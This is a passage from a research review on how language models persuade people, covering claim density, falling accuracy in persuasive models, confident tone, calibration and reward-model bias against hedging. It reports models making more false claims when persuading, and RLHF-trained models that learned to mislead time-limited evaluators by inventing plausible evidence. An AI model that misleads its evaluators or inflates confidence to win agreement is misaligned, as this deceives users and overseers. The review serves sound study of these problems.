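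The model was most persuasive when prompted to present plenty of facts and evidence. Prompting it to appeal to participants' moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than simply prompting it to be as persuasive as possible.

To find out why, the team measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, whether true or false. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims, and on a sample of messages its counts agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' counts (r = 0.87). Prompts that produced more claims also persuaded more people, with an average gain of 0.30 points per extra claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is much less certain than the slope.

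Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that commercial developers had post-trained. These percentages describe differences between versions of the chatbot, not between people. The team randomized prompts rather than claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a model's tone, choice of arguments and reply length, any of which could contribute to the effect.

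### Persuasion and accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 points higher | 12.5 points lower |
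| Reward model, open models | 2.32 points higher | 2.2 points lower |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | No reliable change | 4.9 points higher |
| Telling a model to make up information | No reliable change | 2.5 points lower |

Accuracy fell especially far when the models were prompted to use evidence. With that prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

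False claims might persuade better than true ones, or models might make more mistakes when they make more claims. The second explanation looks more likely. Llama 3.1 405B became no more persuasive when told to make up information, though this is a weak test because the instruction added so few false claims. Stronger evidence is that conditions with more false claims were not reliably more persuasive once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims.

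People who talk to a more persuasive model will encounter more false claims, even if those claims are only a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These changed opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. They averaged 22.5 claims each instead of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16%, which works out to nearly seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

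### AI at human speed

If chatbots persuade by making many claims, they should lose their advantage when they have to write as slowly and briefly as people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), as part of four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters changed political opinions by 8.3 points, and AI changed them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

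The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the next experiment, the team limited some of the AI's replies to about 55 words and delayed them by about 92 seconds. These limits reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5) and the number of claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The limited AI tied with the debaters, who had by then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying its replies.

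The limits also lowered participants' ratings of the AI. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

Claim density also predicted which kinds of persuader did best. Across 13 conditions, some human and some AI, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. On the fitted line, each doubling of the number of claims went with the same gain. Counting only accurate claims lowered the 89% to 75%. With just 13 averages, some of that difference could be chance, but another result also suggests that accuracy mattered little. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied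 or made things up.

The R² of 0.89, too, describes differences between averages, not between people. The kinds of persuader also differed in other ways. A champion debater makes more claims than a random member of the public, but probably also chooses better ones and explains them more clearly.

Two further analyses partly address this problem. When Hackenburg and colleagues analyzed the number of claims and the number of words together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. When they compared AI and human conversations with similar numbers of claims, leaving out the slowed-down AI, the AI's lead shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer reliable (−1.1 to 3.0). Claims could therefore account for most of the AI's lead, but both analyses are correlational. The experiment with slower AI changed the length, speed and number of claims of its replies together, so it cannot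 show which of them mattered. Long, rapid replies might also leave people less time to think of objections.

### Emphatic words

A confident tone may also explain AI's success, and one study gives this some support. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

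| Persuader argued for | Chose Claude's answer | Chose the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while human persuaders wrote 14. Claude's messages scored as harder to read on standard readability formulas, so readability probably doesn't explain its success.

Liu and colleagues also counted three kinds of word in the messages: hedges, which express uncertainty ("maybe"), boosters, which express a high degree ("deeply"), and maximizers, which express the highest degree ("completely"). Claude used more maximizers than people did, but fewer boosters and hedges. Only maximizers predicted how often quiz takers chose the persuader's answer.

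To estimate how much of Claude's lead maximizers might explain, the team used a mediation analysis. In its simplest form, this multiplies two numbers:

part of the lead = a × b

Here a is how many more maximizers Claude used, and b is how much more often quiz takers followed a persuader for each extra maximizer, with maximizers counted relative to message length. With a = 0.15 and b = 10.4, maximizers account for about 1.5 percentage points. In an analysis that also included message length and other features, they accounted for 1.4 points of a total lead of 7.9, or just under a fifth. The estimate for message length was larger, at 4.8 points, but too uncertain to rule out zero.

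Even the smaller figure may overstate the effect of emphatic words. Liu and colleagues did not randomly assign persuaders to use maximizers such as "completely", and they warn that maximizers may stand in for unmeasured features of the text. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude but persuaded people less. DeepSeek's overall success rate was not reliably higher than that of the human persuaders in the first experiment.

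However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than champion debaters and other human persuaders did. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the AI's lead.

These findings are compatible. Emphatic words may help whoever uses them, but they can't explain why a persuader who uses them less than its rivals succeeds. The two tasks were also very different. Quiz takers read short messages about questions they often couldn't answer themselves, so they had good reason to notice how sure the persuader sounded. Confidence likewise helped the advisers in Sah and colleagues' experiments most when participants got no feedback. By contrast, people who discussed a policy with AI for 14 minutes had dozens of claims to consider. Liu and colleagues did not report how many claims their persuaders made, so longer or more emphatic messages may have persuaded partly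 because they contained more claims.

The quiz results also suggest that people learn to discount a persuasive AI. Claude's lead started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, though the decline was reliable only on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one chose its answers 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. Resisting a human persuader in the same way had no such effect.

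### Taking the evidence away

The most direct test of style without evidence comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*. They asked 1,290 US adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate how confident they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then argued against the theory, and participants rated it again. Different groups had different versions of the conversation, including these:

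| Version | Average fall in belief | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| No evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |
| Answers as short as possible | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Participants think of the conversation as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |

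Only the version without evidence was reliably less effective than the standard one. In that version, GPT-4 could still write smoothly and was told to say that the theory was false, but it reduced belief only about a third as much as the standard version did. Part of that reduction may not have come from persuasion, because in a second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had talked to an AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

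However, when GPT-4 left out the evidence, it also told more stories and used more analogies, and in 91% of its first messages it asked participants to think about people affected by the events in question, such as the victims of 9/11. If this put some believers off, the experiment exaggerates how much evidence helps. Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between storytelling and changes in belief, but one of their analyses suggested that appeals to empathy slightly reduced the effect.

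The version without evidence also contained few citations or specific details, so the experiment cannot separate the persuasive effect of a fact from the authority that a named source or precise figure might give it. In other analyses, factual rebuttals and references to sources or experts were both associated with larger drops in belief, while rapport made no reliable difference.

The results for the short version are evidence against the idea that AI persuades by overwhelming people with text. The short version had 588 words and 17.7 claims per conversation, compared with 1,226 words and 26.2 claims in the standard version. The AI kept most of its factual rebuttals and mainly cut its attempts to build rapport. Belief fell by an estimated 2.7 points more than in the standard version, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. The experiment could reliably detect only differences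 of about 6 or 7 points, so it cannot rule out that brevity made the AI modestly less persuasive.

In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the participant's theory reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation. Most of the effect therefore did not require the AI to respond to objections or build a relationship.

### Does the number of claims predict the results?

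The experiments with slower AI and shorter answers seem to disagree about whether making fewer claims matters. A rough calculation can show how serious the conflict is. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, 4.2 points went with a fall from 37 claims to 12. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, and claims were the whole reason for the loss, the slope is

4.2 / ln(37/12) ≈ 3.7

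or about 2.6 points for each doubling. The table uses this slope to predict the results of three other comparisons. The debaters' numbers of claims follow from the report that coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%.

| Comparison | Claims | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before and after coaching | 3.0 to 4.6 | +1.6 | +1.0 (−0.5 to 2.5) |
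| Coached debaters and slowed-down AI | 4.6 to 12 | +3.6 | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) |
| Standard and short answers about conspiracies | 26.2 to 17.7 | −1.5 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |

For the short answers, the predicted loss of 1.5 points is right at the edge of the interval, so the two experiments are in some tension but do not clearly contradict each other. The calculation is rough because one experiment measured political opinions and the other belief in conspiracy theories, and they used different AI models and counted claims differently. Cutting a large number of claims by a third is also a much smaller change than cutting it by two-thirds. The earlier estimate of 0.30 points per claim fits less well. It predicts that short answers would lose about 2.6 points, which is outside the interval, and that slowing the AI down would reduce the effect by 7.5 points instead of 4.2. Extra claims probably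 add less once a conversation already contains many.

The comparison with the coached debaters is a bigger problem for the idea that the number of claims explains everything. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the debaters, in messages of similar length and with similar delays, but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have made up the difference by choosing better claims or through some other skill. The AI may also have lost much of its advantage because its replies were shorter and slower, rather than because they contained fewer claims.

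The reward model from the 2025 experiments is another exception. It increased the effect of open models by 2.32 points but added 1.15 claims per conversation. If the baseline was 5.6 claims, the average across all conditions, the slope predicts a gain of only 0.7 points. Most of the gain probably didn't come from the number of claims. It could have come from more relevant claims, better arguments or a more persuasive style.

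### Reasons or a cue?

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim might add to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, as inattentive students did in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment on a graduation exam.

False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, but this doesn't settle whether AI persuades by style or by what it claims. Someone who believes a false statistic about immigration still has a reason, although a bad one, to change their mind. Participants' ratings don't settle it either. People said the faster AI made stronger arguments and taught them more, but they might say the same if they were merely impressed by how much it wrote.

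How long the effects last is slightly more informative, because the elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes based on cues fade faster than those based on careful thought. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI had also been better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation.

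The human persuaders made far fewer claims and their effect lasted no longer, so the rapid fading may not mean that people had responded to a cue. The rate of fading also differs by topic. In Costello and colleagues' original experiments on conspiracy theories, published in 2024, the effect had changed little after two months. Changes in political opinion may fade faster because people keep hearing arguments from the other side, whereas someone who learns why a photograph of the moon landing looks odd may never hear a good reply.

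The experiment with short answers fits the idea that people need the right evidence more than a large amount of it. A better test would keep message length and speed the same and vary the number of claims separately from their relevance. For example, some readers could see three findings about school meals and attendance, while others see the same three mixed with nine true but irrelevant facts about school kitchens. If the irrelevant facts made the case more convincing, people would be using the number of claims as a cue.

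## Are these cues evidence of truth when a machine writes?

Readers can reasonably treat confidence, fluency or repetition as a sign of truth if it appears more often with true claims than with false ones. Human confidence often meets this condition. The confidence that language models express in words is a much weaker sign of truth, even though their internal probabilities contain some information about which answers are right. In recent experiments, people learned to discount an assistant that kept giving wrong answers, but only when someone told them the correct answers.

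### What a confident tone is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. In its odds form,

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 67% means odds of about 2. The likelihood ratio of a cue is how often the cue appears with true claims divided by how often it appears with false ones.

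In this invented example, a person sounds sure in 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones, while a machine sounds sure in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The table shows how likely a listener should think an answer is to be right after hearing each of them, if the listener starts at 50%.

| Speaker | Ratio if sure | Belief if sure | Ratio if unsure | Belief if unsure |
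|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 80/40 = 2 | 67% | 20/60 = 0.33 | 25% |
| Machine | 95/90 = 1.06 | 51% | 5/10 = 0.5 | 33% |

A listener who responds to the machine's confident tone as if it came from the person will overestimate the probability that a claim is true by about 15 percentage points. The machine's rare hedges are still informative, and each should halve the listener's odds that the claim is true.

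The size of the mistake depends on how accurate the machine is, and it is largest on questions the machine often gets wrong. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the reader should start at odds of 9 to 1, and a confident tone should raise their belief only to 90.5%. Using the person's ratio would raise it to 94.7%, an error of about 4 points. So readers can have good reason to trust an accurate machine even if they learn almost nothing from its tone.

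### When ease and repetition are good evidence

The same reasoning can justify relying on fluency. If most of the statements a person has come across are true, a statement that feels easy because they have seen it before is more likely to be true than an unfamiliar one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, and relying on fluency would qualify if most of those statements are true. But the argument covers only ease that comes from past exposure, not ease that comes from a clear font or from a machine that writes every sentence smoothly.

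*Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments, with 712 participants, on whether true information feels easier to process. People judged true statements easier to read than false ones, and true calculations easier to read and to listen to. But a preregistered replication found no difference for statements whose truth the participants didn't know. Believing a statement made it feel easier, whether or not it was true. Ease may therefore mostly reflect what readers already believe, which makes it little help in judging an unfamiliar claim.

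Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) make a similar case for repetition in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*. In their mathematical model, it is rational to believe repeated statements more when a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. If those errors are occasional and random, a claim the source makes several times is less likely to be one of them. Repetition from a source that never erred would add nothing, because the first statement would settle the question.

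Evidence from repetition can build up quickly. Suppose, to simplify, that a source is three times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false, and that each repetition is independent of the last. Someone who starts at 50% should then believe the claim to 75% after hearing it once, 90% after twice and 96% after three times. If the source is more likely to make the claim when it is false, each repetition should lower belief instead.

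To see whether people adapt in this way, Orchinik and colleagues had participants say in three rounds whether they would like, comment on or share 16 news headlines. One group's set had 12 true headlines and the other's had 4. Everyone then rated their belief in 18 headlines, six of which they had seen before. In both groups, three of those six were true, so any difference in the effect of repetition had to come from the surrounding headlines. In the later version of *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, with 4,947 participants, repetition had a substantially smaller effect in the group that saw mostly false headlines, and most people in that group showed no effect. Some apparently believed repeated headlines less.

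A second study, with 2,484 participants, used statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Trust in the speaker predicted the effect of repetition better than anything else the team examined, including the statements' plausibility.

These results make the illusory truth effect look less like a fixed weakness, but it can still mislead people who use a chatbot. In the model, each repetition counts as a separate report. A chatbot's earlier replies are part of its input, so when it restates a claim from its first answer, it usually hasn't checked that claim again. In the example above, belief should rise to 75% at the first statement and stay there when the chatbot repeats the claim. Asking a different chatbot would be a better check, though not an independent one if both learned from much the same text.

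### Cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no effort to send and that nobody can hold the sender to. Such messages can still be informative if the speaker and listener want the same outcome, as Pulford and colleagues' paired students did. But if the speaker only wants the listener to agree, and sounding confident takes no effort, the speaker has reason to sound confident whether the claim is true or false, so the tone is no longer evidence that the claim is true.

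A penalty for confident mistakes can restore the information. In a simple model, a speaker who cares only about the consequences will sound sure when

G > (1 − p) × q × L

Here G is what the speaker gains by sounding sure, p is the probability that the claim is right, q is the probability that someone catches a mistake, and L is what the speaker then loses. Suppose the loss is ten times the gain. If listeners catch half of all mistakes, sounding sure benefits the speaker on average only when the claim is more than 80% likely to be right. If they catch one mistake in ten, it benefits the speaker on average whenever the claim has any chance of being right.

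People who make false claims can damage their reputations, and a doctor or an accountant may also face a lawsuit. Many people also find it uncomfortable, or just difficult, to argue for something they think is false.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this last point. In its experiment, people tried to talk others into answers that the researchers had assigned at random. When the assigned answer was false, they succeeded 43% of the time if they had chosen that answer beforehand and 26% if they had rejected it. The difference may be partly due to the questions, because a question was probably easier when both people had started with the right answer. GPT-5, in the same role, succeeded with 63% of false answers and 78% of true ones, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

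Few of these deterrents apply to a model in the middle of a conversation. It can generate "certainly" as easily as "possibly", and it faces no embarrassment if the answer is wrong. The company behind the model has a reputation to protect, but customers judge a product on thousands of answers and will rarely leave over one misplaced "certainly". Smooth prose and extra decimal places are also weaker evidence of truth when a model writes them. A person may have to understand a subject to explain it clearly, or measure something carefully to report it to a decimal place, but a model can produce a clear explanation or a precise number without that understanding or measurement.

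Developers can build a penalty into training instead. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called LACIE that trains a model against a simulated listener that accepts or rejects answers based on whether they are correct. The method covers explicit phrases such as "I'm not sure" and implicit signs of confidence, such as giving background details or claiming expertise. In the inequality above, this training can catch every mistake, as long as the developers know the right answers. Training that rewards a model for being believed, without checking whether it is right, provides the gain but no penalty for mistakes.

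### What models know and what they express

According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a language model learns from its training text how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. When a user asks a model how sure it is, the reply is also generated text.

Small models can behave much like the machine in the invented example. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work by Cacioli in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, asked for their confidence as a percentage, gave nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were correct. If that rate holds for right and wrong answers alike, the likelihood ratio of high confidence cannot exceed 100/90, or 1.11. The current leading models are far larger, but according to the paper, the same research programme also documented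 the problem in seven frontier models.

Verbal hedges are not much more dependable. Even if a model used phrases such as "it is likely" differently from people, users could learn what they meant if the model used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found that a phrase didn't correspond to a stable level of confidence even within the same model, although the phrases kept a somewhat similar order from one task to another. So a reader may be able to infer that one claim is more reliable than another, but not how reliable either is.

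Yet models contain better information about whether their answers are right than their wording conveys. The probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure this separation with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the invented example, the person's tone has an AUC of 0.70 and the machine's has 0.525. For comparison, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks for a measure based on how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly.

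The same paper distinguishes this ability, discrimination, from calibration. A model that claims to be 90% sure of every answer and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes. Even a well-calibrated score may discriminate too poorly to remove most errors without losing many correct answers. In the paper's illustration, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means withholding more than half of the correct ones too. Perhaps for this reason, most frontier models seldom decline to answer, and so give many false answers.

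Matching a model's wording to its internal confidence is therefore worthwhile, but it would not make the wording fully reliable. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) calls the problem "largely unsolved" but reports progress with a method that rewrites finished answers so that their wording matches a separate estimate of confidence.

### How people read a model's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's internal confidence reaches its readers. Participants saw a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The table compares how well the model's internal confidence and the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

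| Model | Type of question | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing, and on the multiple-choice questions they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The experiment probably exaggerates this overconfidence compared with ordinary use, because it included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but the 2026 research on stated confidence gives little reason to think that their wording has become a good guide to their remaining mistakes.

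In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of their internal confidence. Readers believed the answers more when the model sounded surer. They also believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer with a statement of confidence. But long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

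The team then kept only the ratings where the model's tone matched its internal confidence. In these cases readers were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. People therefore seem to interpret expressions of uncertainty sensibly, and the problem is mainly in what the models express. But judging the model's accuracy better did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across those experiments they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions, so knowing that an answer was doubtful was of limited use without a better one to replace it.

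### Would readers learn to discount the cues?

People sometimes learn to stop responding to an uninformative cue, as Orchinik and colleagues found with repetition. To learn this about a machine's confidence, users have to discover its mistakes. In the invented example, the person and the machine differ mostly in how they sound when they are wrong, with the person sounding sure in 40% of wrong answers and the machine in 90%.

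A user who had found five mistakes could decide that the speaker was like the machine if at least four of the mistakes had sounded sure. This rule would identify the machine 92% of the time and mistake the person for the machine 9% of the time. If the machine is right 90% of the time, finding five mistakes takes about 50 checked answers. If it is right 98% of the time, it takes about 250. As models become more accurate, users therefore get fewer chances to learn how well a model's confidence indicates that its answer is correct.

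Users may also fail to notice mistakes just by reading, as Hackenburg and colleagues' participants seemed to. Jones and colleagues tested what happens over several conversations. Participants, mostly undergraduates, answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an AI told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer in some groups and for the wrong answer in others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then changed their answer.

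| Experiment | Fifth question | Told correct answers after each conversation | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | One they were sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | One they were sure of and had right | No | 38% | 48%, not reliably higher |

Four wrong answers in a row greatly reduced the AI's influence when people got feedback, but not when they didn't. Even with feedback, the AI changed most people's answers on questions they were unsure about. Experiment 3 provides the most convincing comparison because the researchers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not.

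The participants noticed the errors to some extent. In experiment 2, they rated how often each AI was incorrect on a seven-point scale, giving 4.0 to the one that was always wrong and 3.0 to the one that was always right, but they followed both equally. In experiment 1, people who received feedback rated the unreliable AI only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still took its advice 61% of the time. Sah and colleagues found a similar mismatch between how people rated human advisers and how much those advisers influenced them.

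People also trusted the AI before it had built a good record. In experiment 4, with adults recruited online, GPT-5 changed people's answers in 83% of first conversations where it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human advisers. All participants got feedback, and by the fifth conversation GPT-5 changed their answers 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier ones and 55% if it had been right in only two.

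Learning could be easier in real use than in these experiments, because people use chatbots for months rather than for five short conversations, and may care more about getting the answer right than these participants, who earned nothing for accuracy. But it could also be harder, because nobody shows users the correct answer after every conversation, and a chatbot that is usually right gives them much less reason to be suspicious than one that is wrong four times in a row.

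Jones and colleagues also varied how often the AI was right, but not how well its tone matched its accuracy. Participants with feedback apparently learned how far to trust that source. The same thing happened when the AI stated an answer without arguing for it. In experiment 3, with feedback, these bare hints changed 25% of people's answers after four right hints and 6% after four wrong ones. Learning that a chatbot is unreliable is simpler than learning that its "certainly" means little while its occasional "I'm not sure" deserves attention. A user who learns only the simpler lesson will discount the chatbot's hedges along with everything else it says.

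## Do human and automated graders reward style?

Graders often reward style, but not always the styles that persuade readers. Their clearest bias is against hedging. Many automated graders give lower scores to answers that express doubt, even when the answers are right. Emphatic words such as "definitely" raise scores little or not at all compared with a plain statement. The evidence on readability is mixed, and nobody seems to have tested whether a grader gives "5.3%" a higher score than "about 5%". Researchers have reduced some of these biases, though their corrections can overshoot.

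### Scores in place of beliefs

To measure how much a message changes beliefs, researchers have to recruit readers, compare them with a control group, and repeat this for each new version. Anyone comparing thousands of versions will usually rely instead on a grader, a person or model whose rating stands in for the change in belief. A cue that hardly affects readers can still strongly influence which versions are chosen if it affects the grader.

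An automated grader may be an ordinary language model that a developer asks to rate or compare answers, which researchers call a judge. It may also be a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used had learned from measured changes in opinion, but most learn from preferences. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and developers adjust the model until its scores predict these choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

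probability that people prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

The formula doesn't distinguish good reasons from good style. In a hypothetical example, raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in a hedge, and choose the one without it 60% of the time. The formula fits these choices if a hedge lowers an answer's score by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. The model will then tend to subtract that much from any hedged answer, even when the doubt is justified. This can happen even if raters don't dislike hedges. If the hedged answers in the training data also happen to be less accurate, the model may learn to mark down the hedge instead of the mistake.

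A reward model can also learn to favor hedging over confidence. In one training set described in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the chosen answers were longer and more hedged than the rejected ones. After a reward model was trained on this set, the correlation between its preferences on new pairs and differences in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

### Human graders

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to vary their assertiveness or the complexity of their language. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 of these answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error.

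| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they missed most of the errors. They found errors in more than half as many cautious answers as the researchers did, but in only about one-eleventh as many assertive ones. The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked only about 60 answers of each kind. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, so the instructions to write cautiously or assertively changed more than tone.

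Crowdworkers' overall ratings had similar weaknesses. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating far more than a factual error did. More assertive answers also got higher ratings (r = 0.68), though this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of training a model on an imitation of human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program, and earned more for judging correctly. For the programs, Wen and colleagues imitated human graders with a reward for passing two simple tests, because that was roughly how people checked them.

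| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting models misled evaluators far less often.

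The evaluators judged correctness, so the experiment doesn't show that training made the models better at changing opinions. It also doesn't show that tone misled people, because training changed what the models claimed. The trained models argued more consistently for their wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence.

### Hedges cost more than emphasis earns

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how a public reward model scored replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with an expression of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain" scored 0.82, and hedged replies scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies that people would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time.

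People's own preference against hedging was much weaker. In the preference data used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and people chose hedged texts about 9% less often than plain ones. The model therefore seems to have turned a slight dislike of hedging into a severe penalty. The comparison is rough, because the model scored short replies about capital cities, while people compared texts that differed in many other ways.

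Human graders did not favor emphasis either. Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the texts they rejected (2.95%) than in the texts they chose (2.72%). One likely reason is that a plain statement already sounds confident. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as they relied on emphatic ones.

Language models used as judges show a similar pattern. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to text that expressed confidence or doubt, with a larger penalty for doubt. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested models as reviewers of scientific papers and varied hedges and boosters (words such as "clearly") separately. Adding hedges consistently lowered a paper's score, but boosters did not necessarily raise it.

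*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models favour answers with a high confidence score attached over those with a low one, regardless of the answers' quality. This comparison cannot show whether high scores raise an answer's reward or low scores reduce it.

The bias persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that then led a public ranking. They argue that a good reward model should put four kinds of answer in this order:

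1. right and direct
2. right but hedged
3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and direct.

All five models reversed the last two, scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

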